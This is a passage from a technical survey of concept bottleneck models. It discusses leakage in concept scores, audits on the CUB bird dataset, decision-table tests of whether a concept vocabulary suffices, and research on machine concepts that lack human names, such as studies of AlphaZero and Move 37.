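It found that class-level values match the per-image annotations for only about 82% of image–concept pairs. Keeping only the annotations that workers were certain about discards about 45% of the pairs but raises the match to only 84%, so annotator uncertainty is not the main cause of the mismatch. In about 65% of the disagreements, a worker recorded a concept that the species' list marks as absent. This can happen when males and females look different and the majority vote keeps only one sex's pattern.

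A concept layer that copied the workers' judgements perfectly would therefore match the class-level values only 82% of the time, but the CBM and the CEM in the audit matched them about 95% of the time. Saralajew and colleagues conclude that such models predict what is typical of the species, including features that the photo does not show. Some of the difference may also come from workers' mistakes, which a majority vote can correct.

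Saralajew and colleagues next trained classifiers to identify the species from the per-image concept values alone. The best classifier, a small neural network, correctly identified 37.5% of test images, while published concept models reach 70% or more. They caution that 37.5% is a noisy reference, not a strict upper bound, and treat it as the middle of a range without sharp limits. Only one worker annotated each image, and a network that sees the photo may pick up differences in degree that a yes-or-no value loses.

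The classifiers had to work on new photos, so 37.5% is more useful here than a decision table's accuracy ceiling, which would probably be close to 100% with 112 concepts.

**What the scores contain.** To find out where the extra accuracy comes from, Saralajew and colleagues trained linear probes to predict the species from different parts of each model:

| Species accuracy (%) | CBM, per-image labels | CEM, per-image labels | CBM, class-level labels | CEM, class-level labels |
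|---|---|---|---|---|
| The model itself | 58.2 | 67.5 | 72.6 | 76.9 |
| Probe on its concept scores | 57.2 | 52.2 | 69.0 | 69.7 |
| Probe on its rounded scores | 52.1 | 38.8 | 68.5 | 69.5 |
| Probe on its concept vectors | – | 68.6 | – | 75.0 |

The bypass gap is the difference between the first two rows. For the CEM it is 15.3 points with per-image labels and 7.2 with class-level labels. A probe on the CEM's vectors recovers most or all of this gap, so the information missing from the scores is in the vectors. The CBM's gaps are 1.0 and 3.6 points. A plain CBM has no path around its scores, so these gaps probably reflect differences between the probe and the CBM's own final layer, which was trained with the rest of the network.

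**Hard concepts can leak too.** The third row contradicts the common view that yes-or-no concepts prevent leakage. With class-level labels, rounding barely reduces accuracy, and the rounded values still identify about 69% of the species. Each species has its own list of values, so a network can recognise the species from any cue in the photo and then output the matching list. The yes or no for "yellow wing" may therefore be based on the bird's head.

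Saralajew and colleagues also matched each photo's rounded CEM values to the species with the most similar concept list. On average, the values differed from that list on only 3.9 of the 112 concepts. The matched species was correct for 70.5% of photos and agreed with the CEM's decision for 79.5%.

With per-image labels, a classifier using the CBM's rounded scores still reaches 52.1% accuracy, compared with 37.5% using the annotations. Some of this gap may be legitimate, because a network trained on thousands of photos may judge wing colour more reliably than one crowd worker. But passing on discrete values does not make the sufficiency test reliable.

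*Latent Class Concept Bottleneck Models* (Park, 2026) takes the opposite view and describes a new model with binary concepts as free of leakage. In its experiments on CUB with class-level labels, a hard CBM reached 67.3% accuracy and the new model 72.4%. The disagreement is partly about the word "leakage", which Park uses for information beyond a concept's presence or absence. A binary value cannot contain such information, but it can still be "present" for reasons unrelated to the concept, which is a problem when the value is used to explain a decision.

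**Local features.** A typical image network bases each concept prediction on most of the photo. To limit this, Saralajew and colleagues built models that compute each concept score from one small square patch and trained them only on class-level concept values. They then used a probe to see how much the scores revealed about the species:

| Area behind each score | Species accuracy from scores | Concept accuracy |
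|---|---|---|
| Most of the photo (ResNet-50) | 72% | 95.8% |
| 33 × 33 pixels | 43% | 90.4% |
| 17 × 17 pixels | 32% | 84.0% |
| 9 × 9 pixels | 16% | 76.2% |

The fall from 72% to 43% suggests that much of the species information came from outside the relevant part of the bird. Leakage accounts for only part of the fall, because a small patch also misses real shapes and patterns, as the drop in concept accuracy indicates. Saralajew and colleagues warn that changing the network may alter more than the patch size. The 33-pixel version reached only 25% with per-image labels, so its results lie on both sides of the 37.5% reference.

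Adding the species to the training objective made the 33-pixel model's concept scores more useful for identifying the bird but less accurate as descriptions of it. Species accuracy rose from 43% to 55%, while concept accuracy fell from 90.4% to 70.6%.

A concept score normally depends on the length of the network's feature vector as well as on how well the features match the concept. In a separate experiment, Saralajew and colleagues fixed the lengths of the feature and concept vectors in an ordinary CBM. Species accuracy fell from 39.8% to 3.4%, but concept accuracy fell only from 82.8% to 81.6%. The researchers conclude that the lengths carry information about the species, although restricting the scores to a narrow range may also have made the task harder to learn.

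**Looking at the wrong part.** Small patches make it possible to trace each score to a place in the photo. For each correctly predicted concept, Saralajew and colleagues checked whether the strongest patch lay within about 34 pixels of the right body part, in images 224 pixels wide:

| Body part | Trained on class-level labels | Trained on per-image labels |
|---|---|---|
| Head | 80% | 59% |
| Body | 18% | 46% |
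| Wing | 21% | 39% |
| Tail | 1% | 8% |
| Leg | 3% | 4% |

With class-level labels, the model mostly used the head to predict concepts about the body, wings and tail. The head is a good clue to the species, and the species determines every label. Per-image labels weakened this shortcut but did not solve the problem for tails and legs.

The last test blurred the body part that a concept describes. In the 33-pixel model, the concept's score fell by 0.437 on a scale from −1 to 1, which was 0.355 more than for a random area. In the CEM, it fell by only 0.034 on a scale from 0 to 1, or 0.017 more than for a random area. Yet the blurring changed the CEM's choice of species in 19.4% of cases. Someone inspecting the CEM's concept scores would usually see almost no reason for the change. If the choice changes but the rounded scores stay the same, the original and blurred photos form a conflicting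 pair in a decision table of predicted values.

### Is leakage a defect?

*There Was Never a Bottleneck in Concept Bottleneck Models* treats leakage as a design flaw, because a user who changes the collar score may also change other information the score contains. The CBMs in the study even retained information useless for the task, such as an object's vertical position.

The paper's remedy is to penalize any information in a score beyond its concept. In the object-shape task, the strongest penalty removed all measurable leakage and cut accuracy from 99.9% to 24.9%. On CUB, accuracy fell from 77.6% to 73.5%, but some leakage remained. The paper does not treat the lost accuracy as a bad result, because that accuracy depended on information that the concepts do not contain.

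*Leakage and Interpretability in Concept-Based Models* gives the example of a model that recommends cancer treatment using concepts that describe a local biopsy, such as tumour grade. The right treatment also depends on whether the cancer has spread, which is not among the concepts. If, during training, the tumour-grade score comes to encode information about spread, a doctor who corrects the grade may unknowingly erase that information and change the recommendation for the wrong reason.

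In June 2026, Espinosa Zarlenga defended some leakage on practical grounds, since a model confined to an incomplete concept list will be inaccurate. Espinosa Zarlenga calls leakage benign when it meets two conditions. To state them, split each concept's representation into a part c̄ᵢ that a correction changes and a remainder rᵢ, and write r for all the remainders together:

- Sufficiency: I(y; r | c) ≈ I(y; x | c). The remainders contain the information about the label that the concepts lack.
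- Localisation: I(y; c̄ᵢ | rᵢ, ĉ₋ᵢ) ≈ I(y; cᵢ | c₋ᵢ). The label information specific to concept i is in the part that a correction changes. Here ĉ₋ᵢ and c₋ᵢ stand for all the other concepts.

Espinosa Zarlenga tested the idea on CUB with only 22 concepts. One model had 500 unlabelled numbers in addition to its concept scores, and it was trained partly by predicting the species with all concepts set to their true values. It reached 73.3% accuracy, compared with 47.6% for a CBM without leakage, and predicted the concepts about equally well. It also improved more when someone corrected its concepts. Several leaky models trained without the true concept values hardly improved after such corrections, so Espinosa Zarlenga accepts that leakage can do harm.

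Espinosa Zarlenga compared how the two models use concepts by looking at the five largest weights for each species. On average, 4.3 of the five were the same in both models. This overlap is weaker evidence of similarity than it seems, because hundreds of smaller weights on the unlabelled numbers can together matter more than the top five. The 26-point difference in accuracy suggests that these smaller weights matter a great deal.

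In another of Espinosa Zarlenga's experiments, an ordinary network with no bottleneck and no training objective for predicting concepts also learned to respond well to concept corrections. Responding well to corrections therefore shows that the concepts influence the decision, but not that they suffice for it.

Much of the dispute is about which models to build. A clinic may reasonably prefer a model that is right 73% of the time and explains part of each decision over one that is right 48% of the time and explains everything. Espinosa Zarlenga argues that such partial explanations are useful. Whether the leakage is benign doesn't matter for the sufficiency test, because benign and harmful leakage can both produce inconsistent profiles. Saralajew and colleagues take a similar position. They accept that some leakage may be harmless, but want to identify its source before crediting the accuracy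 to the concepts.

### Comparing annotated and predicted values

A tester can look for leakage by building two decision tables for the same inputs and model outputs, one with annotated concept values and the other with the model's predicted concept values, rounded to yes or no. The annotations should describe each individual image, since class-level values can hide conflicts in the table.

| Annotated table | Predicted table | Likely explanation |
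|---|---|---|
| consistent | consistent | The concepts suffice for these inputs, unless the profiles are too small to reveal conflicts. |
| inconsistent | consistent | The concept layer separates inputs that the annotators recorded as alike. |
| consistent | inconsistent | The decision follows the real concepts, but through unrounded scores or a bypass. |
| inconsistent | inconsistent | Unrounded scores or a bypass affect the decision, and the annotated concepts do not account for it. |

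For a hard CBM, only the annotated table can reveal a problem. Suppose the wolf and dog model is a hard CBM that predicts a collar in photos 4 and 10, where the annotator recorded none. Because of those two entries alone, γ is 1 in the predicted table but 0.4 in the annotated table.

The tester can also put the annotated values into the final network. Photos 4 and 10 then change from "dog" to "wolf", and the other eight outputs stay the same, so agreement with the original outputs equals the 80% ceiling.

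The next step is to look at the two photos. If both dogs have collars half hidden by fur, the annotator was wrong, and correcting the table raises its γ to 1. If there are no collars but both dogs are lying on a sofa, the concept layer may be predicting a collar from the sofa. Blurring the neck, as in the CUB audit, would help to test this. If the layer still predicts a collar, the prediction probably depends on something else in the photo.

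With a vocabulary as long as CUB's, both tables would look consistent because few photos share a profile. The tester can instead train one predictor of the model's outputs on the annotated values and another on the predicted values, then compare them on new photos. No published study appears to have done this for a model's own outputs. The CUB audit comes closest, but its target is species. For the CBM with per-image labels, accuracy rises from 37.5% with annotated values to 52.1% with rounded predictions and 57.2% with exact scores. The first increase reflects both hidden species cues and any gain from better concept values, while the second comes from information that rounding removes.

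## Tracing leftover conflicts to unnamed features

In the wolf and dog table, photos 1 and 4 have the same profile but different outputs. If their concept values are right and the model is deterministic, something outside the vocabulary caused the difference.

The conflict does not show which unnamed feature caused it. Two photos of different animals differ in almost every pixel, so there are many candidates. Nor does it show whether the same feature caused every conflict. Photo 4 may differ from photos 1 to 3 in its background, while photo 10 differs from photo 9 in the animal's posture. Counting conflicts cannot settle this when there are only two possible decisions, because adding a single yes-or-no column that copies the model's outputs would always remove them all.

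People may not even be able to name the feature. Researchers can often change a network's output by altering an image so slightly that nobody sees a difference. The two images then have the same profile in any vocabulary of visible properties but different outputs, which makes them a real conflict.

### Ruling out other causes

Before looking for an unnamed feature, a tester should check four more ordinary explanations:

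| Possible cause | Check | Result that supports it |
|---|---|---|
| Randomness in the model | Run the same input repeatedly | The output changes although the input does not |
| Outputs near the decision threshold | Compare the scores behind the two outputs | The scores are almost equal |
| Wrong concept values | Annotate again without showing the outputs | Values change more often for conflicting inputs than for consistent ones |
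| Values cut too coarsely | Divide a concept more finely | The finer values remove more conflicts than random divisions do |

The first two checks need only the model, so it makes sense to start with them.

Running the same input repeatedly can reveal randomness. If the output differs in 10% of runs, 20 runs have an 88% chance of showing this at least once. Switching off deliberate randomness does not always make outputs repeatable, because parallel processors can add numbers in a different order each time. The different order can change the last digits of a score and flip an output that is very close to the threshold.

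**Near the threshold.** Suppose the model gives photo 9 a 51% probability of "wolf" and photo 10 a 49% probability. A slight difference in lighting could explain the conflict, so a search for a nameable feature would probably be wasted. A pair with probabilities of 97% and 6% is a much better place to look. To see whether the threshold explains most conflicts, the tester can compare the margins (the gap between the two highest probabilities) in consistent and inconsistent profiles. Pairs with small margins should still count towards γ, because the people affected get different decisions.

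**Wrong annotations.** The annotators who check the values should not see the model's outputs, the earlier values or which inputs conflict. They should also check some inputs from consistent profiles as controls, because any second round of annotation will change some values. With seven concepts, the 5% error rate in the earlier example would put about 30% of images in a wrong profile, so a second round could remove some conflicts just by moving one image to another profile. The controls show how often values change where there was no conflict, and may reveal conflicts that an earlier error had hidden.

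Nápoles and colleagues proposed new values for the two Derm7pt images with hairpin vessels, but they had already picked out those images as an example of a conflict, so their re-examination is a useful suggestion rather than a blind test.

**Coarse values.** Photos 1 to 3 might show dark grey coats and photo 4 a light grey one. Splitting "grey coat" into two values would then remove the conflict, and the explanation would need a finer scale instead of a new concept. Splitting a value never lowers γ, so the tester should compare this split with random splits into groups of the same sizes.

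### Searching for the missing concept

The conflicts that remain can guide a search:

1. Pair inputs that have the same profile but different decisions, starting with the pairs whose scores differ most.
2. Compare several pairs and propose a property that separates the outputs.
3. Ask annotators who cannot see the outputs to record that property for every input, and add it to the table as a column.
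4. Compare the gain in γ with the gain from random columns.
5. Change the property in the input and see whether the decision changes.

Suppose a tester compares the conflicting photos and notices snow. Earlier examples placed the snow differently, but here it appears in the four "wolf" photos and in photo 5:

| Photos | Pointed ears | Grey coat | Collar | Snow | Model's output |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
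| 1–3 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 | W |
| 4 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | D |
| 5 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | D |
| 6 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | D |
| 7, 8 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 | D |
| 9 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 | W |
| 10 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | D |

Every profile is now consistent, so γ rises from 0.4 to 1. Photos 1 and 4 differ only in snow, and photos 1 and 5 differ only in the collar, so every reduct must contain both concepts. The two are enough because the rule "wolf if there is snow and no collar, otherwise dog" matches all ten outputs. The only reduct is therefore {collar, snow}, and ears and coat are not needed.

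Before the snow column was added, three of the six criteria for a reduct kept the grey coat. All six now give {collar, snow}. The coat seemed necessary only because it helped separate groups of photos with different amounts of snow.

#### Comparing the gain with random columns

A new column can never lower γ, so a rise is weak evidence by itself. There are 252 ways to place snow in five of the ten photos. The resulting columns raise γ to 0.69 on average, and 16 of them (6.3%) raise it to 1.

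The evidence is weaker if the tester tried several properties before finding snow. With ten unrelated properties, each present in five photos, the chance that at least one gives γ = 1 is about 48%. As in the earlier permutation tests, the tester should compare the best proposed column with the best of an equal number of random columns and then repeat the test on new photos.

Random controls matter just as much for a long list of continuous concept scores. Tapli and colleagues, whose bottleneck models worked with random strings as concepts, explain that many recent designs use one matrix to turn image features into concept scores and a second to turn those scores into labels. The two multiply into a single matrix, so the model can behave like an ordinary linear classifier whatever the concepts are called. An added concept may therefore improve accuracy for reasons unrelated to its name.

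#### Changing the input

If snow makes the difference, removing it from photo 1 should change the output to "dog", and adding it to photos 4 and 10 should change theirs to "wolf". Adding it to photo 7 should not change the output, because that animal has a collar.

A combination missing from the table gives a stricter test. For example, the rule predicts that the model will output "wolf" for a brown dog with floppy ears standing in snow without a collar. If the output is "dog", ears or coat also matter.

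An edit can change more than the tester intended. Painting snow into a photo also brightens it and hides the ground. If white sand has the same effect on the output, the missing feature is probably pale ground rather than snow. Changing an area of the same size in some other way shows how much editing alone affects the output.

#### Proposals that fail on new examples

Properties that separate a few examples are easy to propose, but many fail on new ones. Press and Golubev (2026), in *Explaining Chess and Go with Discovered Motifs*, measured this by asking eight language models why the chess program Stockfish prefers one move to another. The models received four positions that followed the better move and four that followed a weaker one. They proposed yes-or-no properties, written as short programs, that should hold only for the first group.

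The test used 24 new positions, including eight near misses, in which play began with the better move but a later mistake lost the advantage. A property's score was its accuracy on the group where it was least accurate. With direct prompting, the models averaged between 0.031 and 0.173. For one position, Claude Fable 5 proposed the property of having White's queen on d1 and Black's on a5, which fitted the examples but was also true of every near miss.

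Press and Golubev got better results by first collecting properties that are more common in winning positions than in losing ones, then choosing from these the properties that fitted each move. The average scores rose to between 0.174 and 0.296, still below the roughly 0.35 that random answers would average. Real properties can score below chance because they often give the same answer for similar positions and so fail one group completely.

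Fifteen titled chess players compared explanations from the two methods and preferred the new ones 59.9% of the time (95% interval: 48.5% to 70.9%). Press and Golubev do not claim that the properties reproduce Stockfish's reasoning.

For the wolf and dog model, a near miss would be a photo that shows snow and no collar but that the model labels "dog". A tester who looks only at the original conflicting pairs would never find one.

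### AnyBottle

Matching exact profiles works poorly with a long vocabulary because few inputs share a profile. *AnyBottle* (Stammer, Rao and colleagues, October 2026) presents a method that avoids this problem. It compares a "student", which predicts from concepts, with a "teacher", an ordinary classifier, and adds concepts where the student fails.

Both work from the features of a fixed image network. The candidate concepts come from a sparse autoencoder, a network trained to break those features down into many simpler ones, of which only a few are active at once. Here it supplies 8,192 candidates without names. The method then works as follows:

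1. Select the concept that best matches the variation in the teacher's outputs. For tasks with many classes, the search can start with one concept per class.
2. Predict the teacher's outputs from the selected concepts and calculate the part that remains unexplained.
3. Take the images with the largest unexplained part and find the areas that matter to the teacher's output but not to the student's.
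4. List the unselected concepts that are most active in those areas.
5. Add the concept that best matches the unexplained part, and retrain the student.
6. Repeat from step 2 until the student is about as accurate as the teacher or new concepts stop helping.
7. Train the final predictor to work with any number of concepts from the start of the list, so that easy images need only a few.
8. Name the selected concepts.

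Write Y for the teacher's outputs on all images, C for the values of the selected concepts plus a constant column, and W for the weights that fit Y best. The unexplained part is

R = Y − CW.

A candidate concept with values c gets the score ‖cᵀR‖ / ‖c‖, which is high when the concept is active on images with similar unexplained outputs.

Naming comes last because careful naming is practical for a few dozen concepts but not for thousands. An automated agent generates or edits images to find out what activates each concept, and Stammer and colleagues recommend that people check the names.

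They also tested what happens when the method adds concepts at random:

| Images | Concepts selected | Accuracy minus teacher's (points) | Concepts with random selection | Accuracy minus teacher's (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Imagenette (10 varied classes) | 34 | +0.3 | 185 | +0.2 |
| 10 dog breeds | 37 | −1.8 | 129 | −1.4 |
| 15 types of machine | 110 | +0.3 | 265 | +0.4 |
| 20 animals and machines | 76 | −0.3 | 150 | −0.9 |
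| 102 flowers | 166 | +1.1 | 231 | +1.0 |
| 7 types of skin lesion | 447 | −2.2 | 428 | −11.7 |

On the first five datasets, random concepts came about as close to the teacher's accuracy as the selected ones. Matching the teacher's accuracy is therefore weak evidence that the student uses the same features. The stronger result is that the selected sets were smaller, by a factor of more than five on Imagenette. Their concepts were also more coherent, meaning the images that most activated each concept had more in common.

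Some additions are easy to interpret. On Imagenette, the 11th round added a concept for toothed chains, which improved recognition of chainsaws, and the 15th added one for small spheres, which improved recognition of golf balls. Others are harder to interpret. The agent named one concept "gas-station fuel nozzle / car fuel-filler inlet", but several of the images that activated it seem to show a chainsaw handle.

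Stammer and colleagues also compared continuous concept values with yes-or-no values. Using yes-or-no values raised the number of concepts the method needed from 34 to 90 on Imagenette and from 166 to 335 on the flowers, but only from 76 to 79 on the animals and machines. Some apparently missing concepts may therefore be degrees of existing ones. Leakage through the continuous values could also explain part of the difference.

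#### Using the method on an existing vocabulary

AnyBottle starts without any concepts, but a tester could start with the named vocabulary instead. Step 2 would show which outputs the named concepts leave unexplained, and the next steps would suggest what to add. The fit in step 2 uses only weighted sums, so a concept could appear to be missing when the named ones do determine the output, but in a more complicated way, as snow and night did in the XOR example.

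The tester would also have to train the final predictor on the teacher's outputs, so that it imitates the teacher more closely. Stammer and colleagues use those outputs to select concepts, but they train the final predictor on the true labels and compare accuracy instead of individual decisions. In one experiment with sentences from medical abstracts, the student's accuracy was 43.8% and the teacher's was about 27.9%, so the two must often have disagreed.

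The search can find only features that the autoencoder contains. Stammer and colleagues also warn that if the teacher relies on a misleading shortcut, the student may reproduce it. This is a drawback for someone building a reliable classifier, but it helps a tester who wants to find such shortcuts.

### Giving the missing part its own channel

Residual concept bottleneck models use a side channel to capture whatever the named concepts leave out. In some, the channel consists of unlabelled numbers, as in Espinosa Zarlenga's experiment. *Residual Stochastic Concept Bottleneck Models* (Marcou, Espinosa Zarlenga and colleagues, 2026) also describes models that add a second predictor's output to that of the concept-based predictor, and a design that learns extra directions one at a time and then tries to match each with a word.

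Correcting the collar value may have no effect if the residual channel still contains information about the collar. Marcou and colleagues address this by modelling the concept scores and the residual scores together as a multivariate normal distribution. When a user corrects the concepts, the average residual scores change from μᵣ to

μᵣ + Σᵣ꜀ Σ꜀꜀⁻¹ (z꜀ − μ꜀).

Here μ꜀ is the average of the concept scores before the correction, and z꜀ contains the corrected scores. Σ꜀꜀ describes how the concept scores vary together, and Σᵣ꜀ describes how the residual scores vary with the concept scores. A residual score that usually rises with the collar score will therefore rise when the user adds a collar.

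Marcou and colleagues tested a model with 20 yes-or-no residual values on shortened concept lists. They kept 22 of the 112 concepts for CUB's bird species and 9 of the 85 for AwA2, a newer version of the Animals with Attributes photos.

| Accuracy (%) | CUB, 22 concepts | AwA2, 9 concepts |
|---|---|---|
| Hard CBM | 47.9 | 68.2 |
| CBM with residual channel | 68.2 | 91.8 |
| Ordinary network | 64.8 | 92.5 |
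| Linear classifier given the true concept values | 84.9 | 76.2 |

The residual channel adds more than 20 points on both datasets, but the last row suggests that the reasons differ between them. On AwA2, the model with the channel does better than a linear classifier given the true values of all nine concepts, so the channel probably supplies information that those concepts lack.

On CUB, the model reaches 68.2% accuracy with the residual channel, while the true values of the 22 concepts would give 84.9%. Much of the channel's contribution could therefore be compensating for wrongly predicted concepts. The 84.9% is unusually high because CUB's true concept values are the same for every image in a class. Even so, the gain from a residual channel does not measure how much the vocabulary leaves out.

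A small channel can carry a lot of information, since eight yes-or-no values are enough to give each of 200 bird species its own code. In a stress test with 500 residual values, correcting the concepts barely changed the model's accuracy. Corrections worked again when Marcou and colleagues added a version of Espinosa Zarlenga's training with true concept values.

Marcou and colleagues leave open what the residual values represent. A tester could add each value to the decision table as a column and look at the conflicting images it separates. People might then recognise a common feature and name it. For this to reveal anything about an existing model, the tester would have to train the residual CBM on that model's outputs. Even then, the residual channel might reproduce the outputs from features other than those the model uses.

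### Whether people have words for the difference

These searches work best if someone can recognise the missing feature and describe it. Hewitt, Geirhos and Kim (2025), in *We Can't Understand AI Using our Existing Vocabulary*, argue that existing words may be inadequate for this. Their premise is that machines have some concepts that people lack, and that even the concepts that seem to be shared probably differ on closer inspection.

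Hewitt, Geirhos and Kim give the example of a language model unit, named the "sentiment neuron" by its discoverers, whose activity roughly tracks whether a text is positive or negative. They think the familiar name encourages researchers to overlook how the unit differs from human ideas of sentiment. They propose new words for such concepts, or at least a label such as "sentiment" with a subscript M for "machine".

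This kind of mismatch can cause conflicts in a decision table. If the model responds to harnesses as well as collars, a correctly annotated collar column will not explain its outputs. The vocabulary would seem to contain the right concept, but the concept's boundary would be in the wrong place.

Hewitt, Geirhos and Kim consider the objection that models will come to share human concepts as they improve, and reply that systems with superhuman abilities will probably widen the gap. They also consider the objection that a complete map of a network's parts would make new words unnecessary. They doubt that such maps can keep up with larger models, and they point out that a full wiring diagram of a worm's nervous system has not been enough to understand the worm.

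The most important objection here is that people can combine existing words into longer descriptions. Hewitt, Geirhos and Kim accept that this may be possible for any concept, but argue that long descriptions are awkward to use and hard to combine. For example, someone without the word "house" would struggle to talk about houseboats. This is a good reason to invent words, but the sufficiency test can still use long descriptions, because a column's definition can be a whole paragraph if annotators can apply it.

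#### Asking a model to describe a new word

Hewitt, Tafjord and colleagues (2025) taught new words to Gemma 3 4B, a small language model, in *Neologism Learning for Controllability and Self-Verbalization*. They trained only the numbers that represent each new word and left the rest of the model unchanged. The training examples were 2,100 answers with a property such as flattering the user or being one sentence long. They then asked the model to describe the new word in English and replaced the word in the prompt with that description.

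Across seven properties, the new words closed 92% of the gap between the model's usual answers and the training examples. The longer descriptions closed 83%, while the best single synonym for each property closed only 39% on average. But for answers that use "like" unusually often, the description closed only 32% of the gap, while the new word closed all of it.

The experiment supports the view that existing words can express what a model has learned. But the researchers chose properties that already had simple English names, so it is a weaker test of whether existing words can express concepts that people have never thought of.

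A name that reliably affects models may mean something quite different to people. One of Gemma's synonyms for its one-sentence word was "lack". When the researchers asked for "a lack answer", Gemma's average answer fell from 42.9 sentences to 15.8. Gemini 2.5 Flash's median also fell, from 37 sentences to 4.

#### Move 37

Hewitt, Geirhos and Kim take their example of a concept that people lack from the board game Go. In 2016, the program AlphaGo surprised experts with its 37th move in the second game against Lee Sedol, one of the world's best players. The three researchers write that people have yet to understand the general concept behind the move.

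In *AI Finds A Way* (2026), David Silver, who led the AlphaGo project, gives a more optimistic account. Players had learned to use this kind of move, a "shoulder hit", only on the third or fourth line of the board, and AlphaGo played it on the fifth. Silver says players now consider this reasonable and that it has become part of Go knowledge. Both accounts could be right, since players can adopt a move without being able to say in general when it works.

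#### Teaching AlphaZero's concepts to grandmasters

Schut, Tomašev and colleagues (2025), in *Bridging the human–AI knowledge gap through concept discovery and transfer in AlphaZero*, tested whether people can learn concepts that have no name. AlphaZero learned chess by playing against itself, without human games. Schut and colleagues looked for its concepts in three stages:

1. **Find a direction.** They compared the activations along AlphaZero's preferred line of play, zₜ⁺, with those along a worse line, zₜ⁻. They then found the sparsest vector v for which v·zₜ⁺ ≥ v·zₜ⁻ at every step t. The preferred line contains more of whatever v represents. For plans that avoid something, they reversed the inequality.
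2. **Check that it is teachable.** They trained an earlier, weaker version of AlphaZero on positions that illustrated the concept, and tested it on new ones. This stage removed 97.6% of the concepts.
3. **Check that it is new.** They kept a concept only if patterns from AlphaZero's games could reconstruct its vector better than patterns from human games. This removed 27.1% of the rest.

Four grandmasters, all current or former world champions, then solved puzzles based on 13 of the concepts. They studied AlphaZero's solutions and tried new puzzles on the same concepts, without seeing a name or definition for any of them. They found AlphaZero's move in 13 of 52 puzzles (25%) before studying the solutions and in 24 of 51 (47%) afterwards. Results improved for eight concepts, stayed the same for three and got worse for two.

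The evidence is weaker than the paper suggests. It reports an average gain of 0.85 puzzles per concept with a standard error of 0.12, but the published counts imply a standard error of at least 0.32. Schut and colleagues also acknowledge that the grandmasters may have learned to look for counterintuitive moves in general, rather than the specific concepts. A comparison group that studied other AlphaZero positions would have helped to distinguish these explanations. But the scores may understate what the grandmasters learned. The 2023 preprint, *Bridging the Human–AI Knowledge Gap*, reports that they often mentioned AlphaZero's move in their comments but then chose another.

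The study suggests a way to extend a vocabulary without first finding a word for each new concept. A tester could show annotators examples of an unnamed feature and ask them to mark which new inputs have it. If the annotators agree, their answers can fill a column headed "feature 1". The grandmasters had a different task, since they had to find a move rather than say whether a position showed the concept.

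Some of these concepts may not need a new column. Schut and colleagues say that these concepts often combine familiar chess ideas in unusual ways. In one example, AlphaZero gives up its queen for a long-term advantage, whereas human players usually do so for an immediate gain. The sufficiency criterion allows any rule, so a model that combines named concepts in an unfamiliar way does not cause conflicts. In such a case, people lack the rule but may already have words for everything in it.

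#### How much remains unnamed

*Acquisition of chess knowledge in AlphaZero*, an earlier study of the same system, found that probes could predict many human chess concepts from the system's activations, even though AlphaZero had never seen a human game. This makes it more likely that human words cover a good part of what such systems represent, but a concept that a probe can detect may not affect the model's moves.

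Lomasov, Goldfeder and colleagues (2025), in *Exploring Human-AI Conceptual Alignment through the Prism of Chess*, were more pessimistic about another chess network, concluding that its deeper layers drift towards alien representations. Their probes detected six human concepts, such as control of the centre, with up to about 85% accuracy in early layers. By the 15th of 18 layers, accuracy had usually fallen to between 50% and 65%. This drop does not show that unnamed concepts have replaced the six named ones, because the deeper layers have to select a move and may discard information that the network no longer needs.

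*A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability* (2025) uses the term "alien concepts" only for concepts that affect a model's computation but that people could never understand. The strong form of a contrasting conjecture, explanatory optimism, is that people could understand everything a neural network does if they had enough time, good explanations and aids such as memory devices. The weaker form covers only most of the network's behaviour.

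A leftover conflict does not show which of these views is right. If a search fails, the feature may be alien to humans, or the testers may have looked at too few pairs or asked the wrong people. In the Go example, players saw no value in a shoulder hit on the fifth line until AlphaGo played one.
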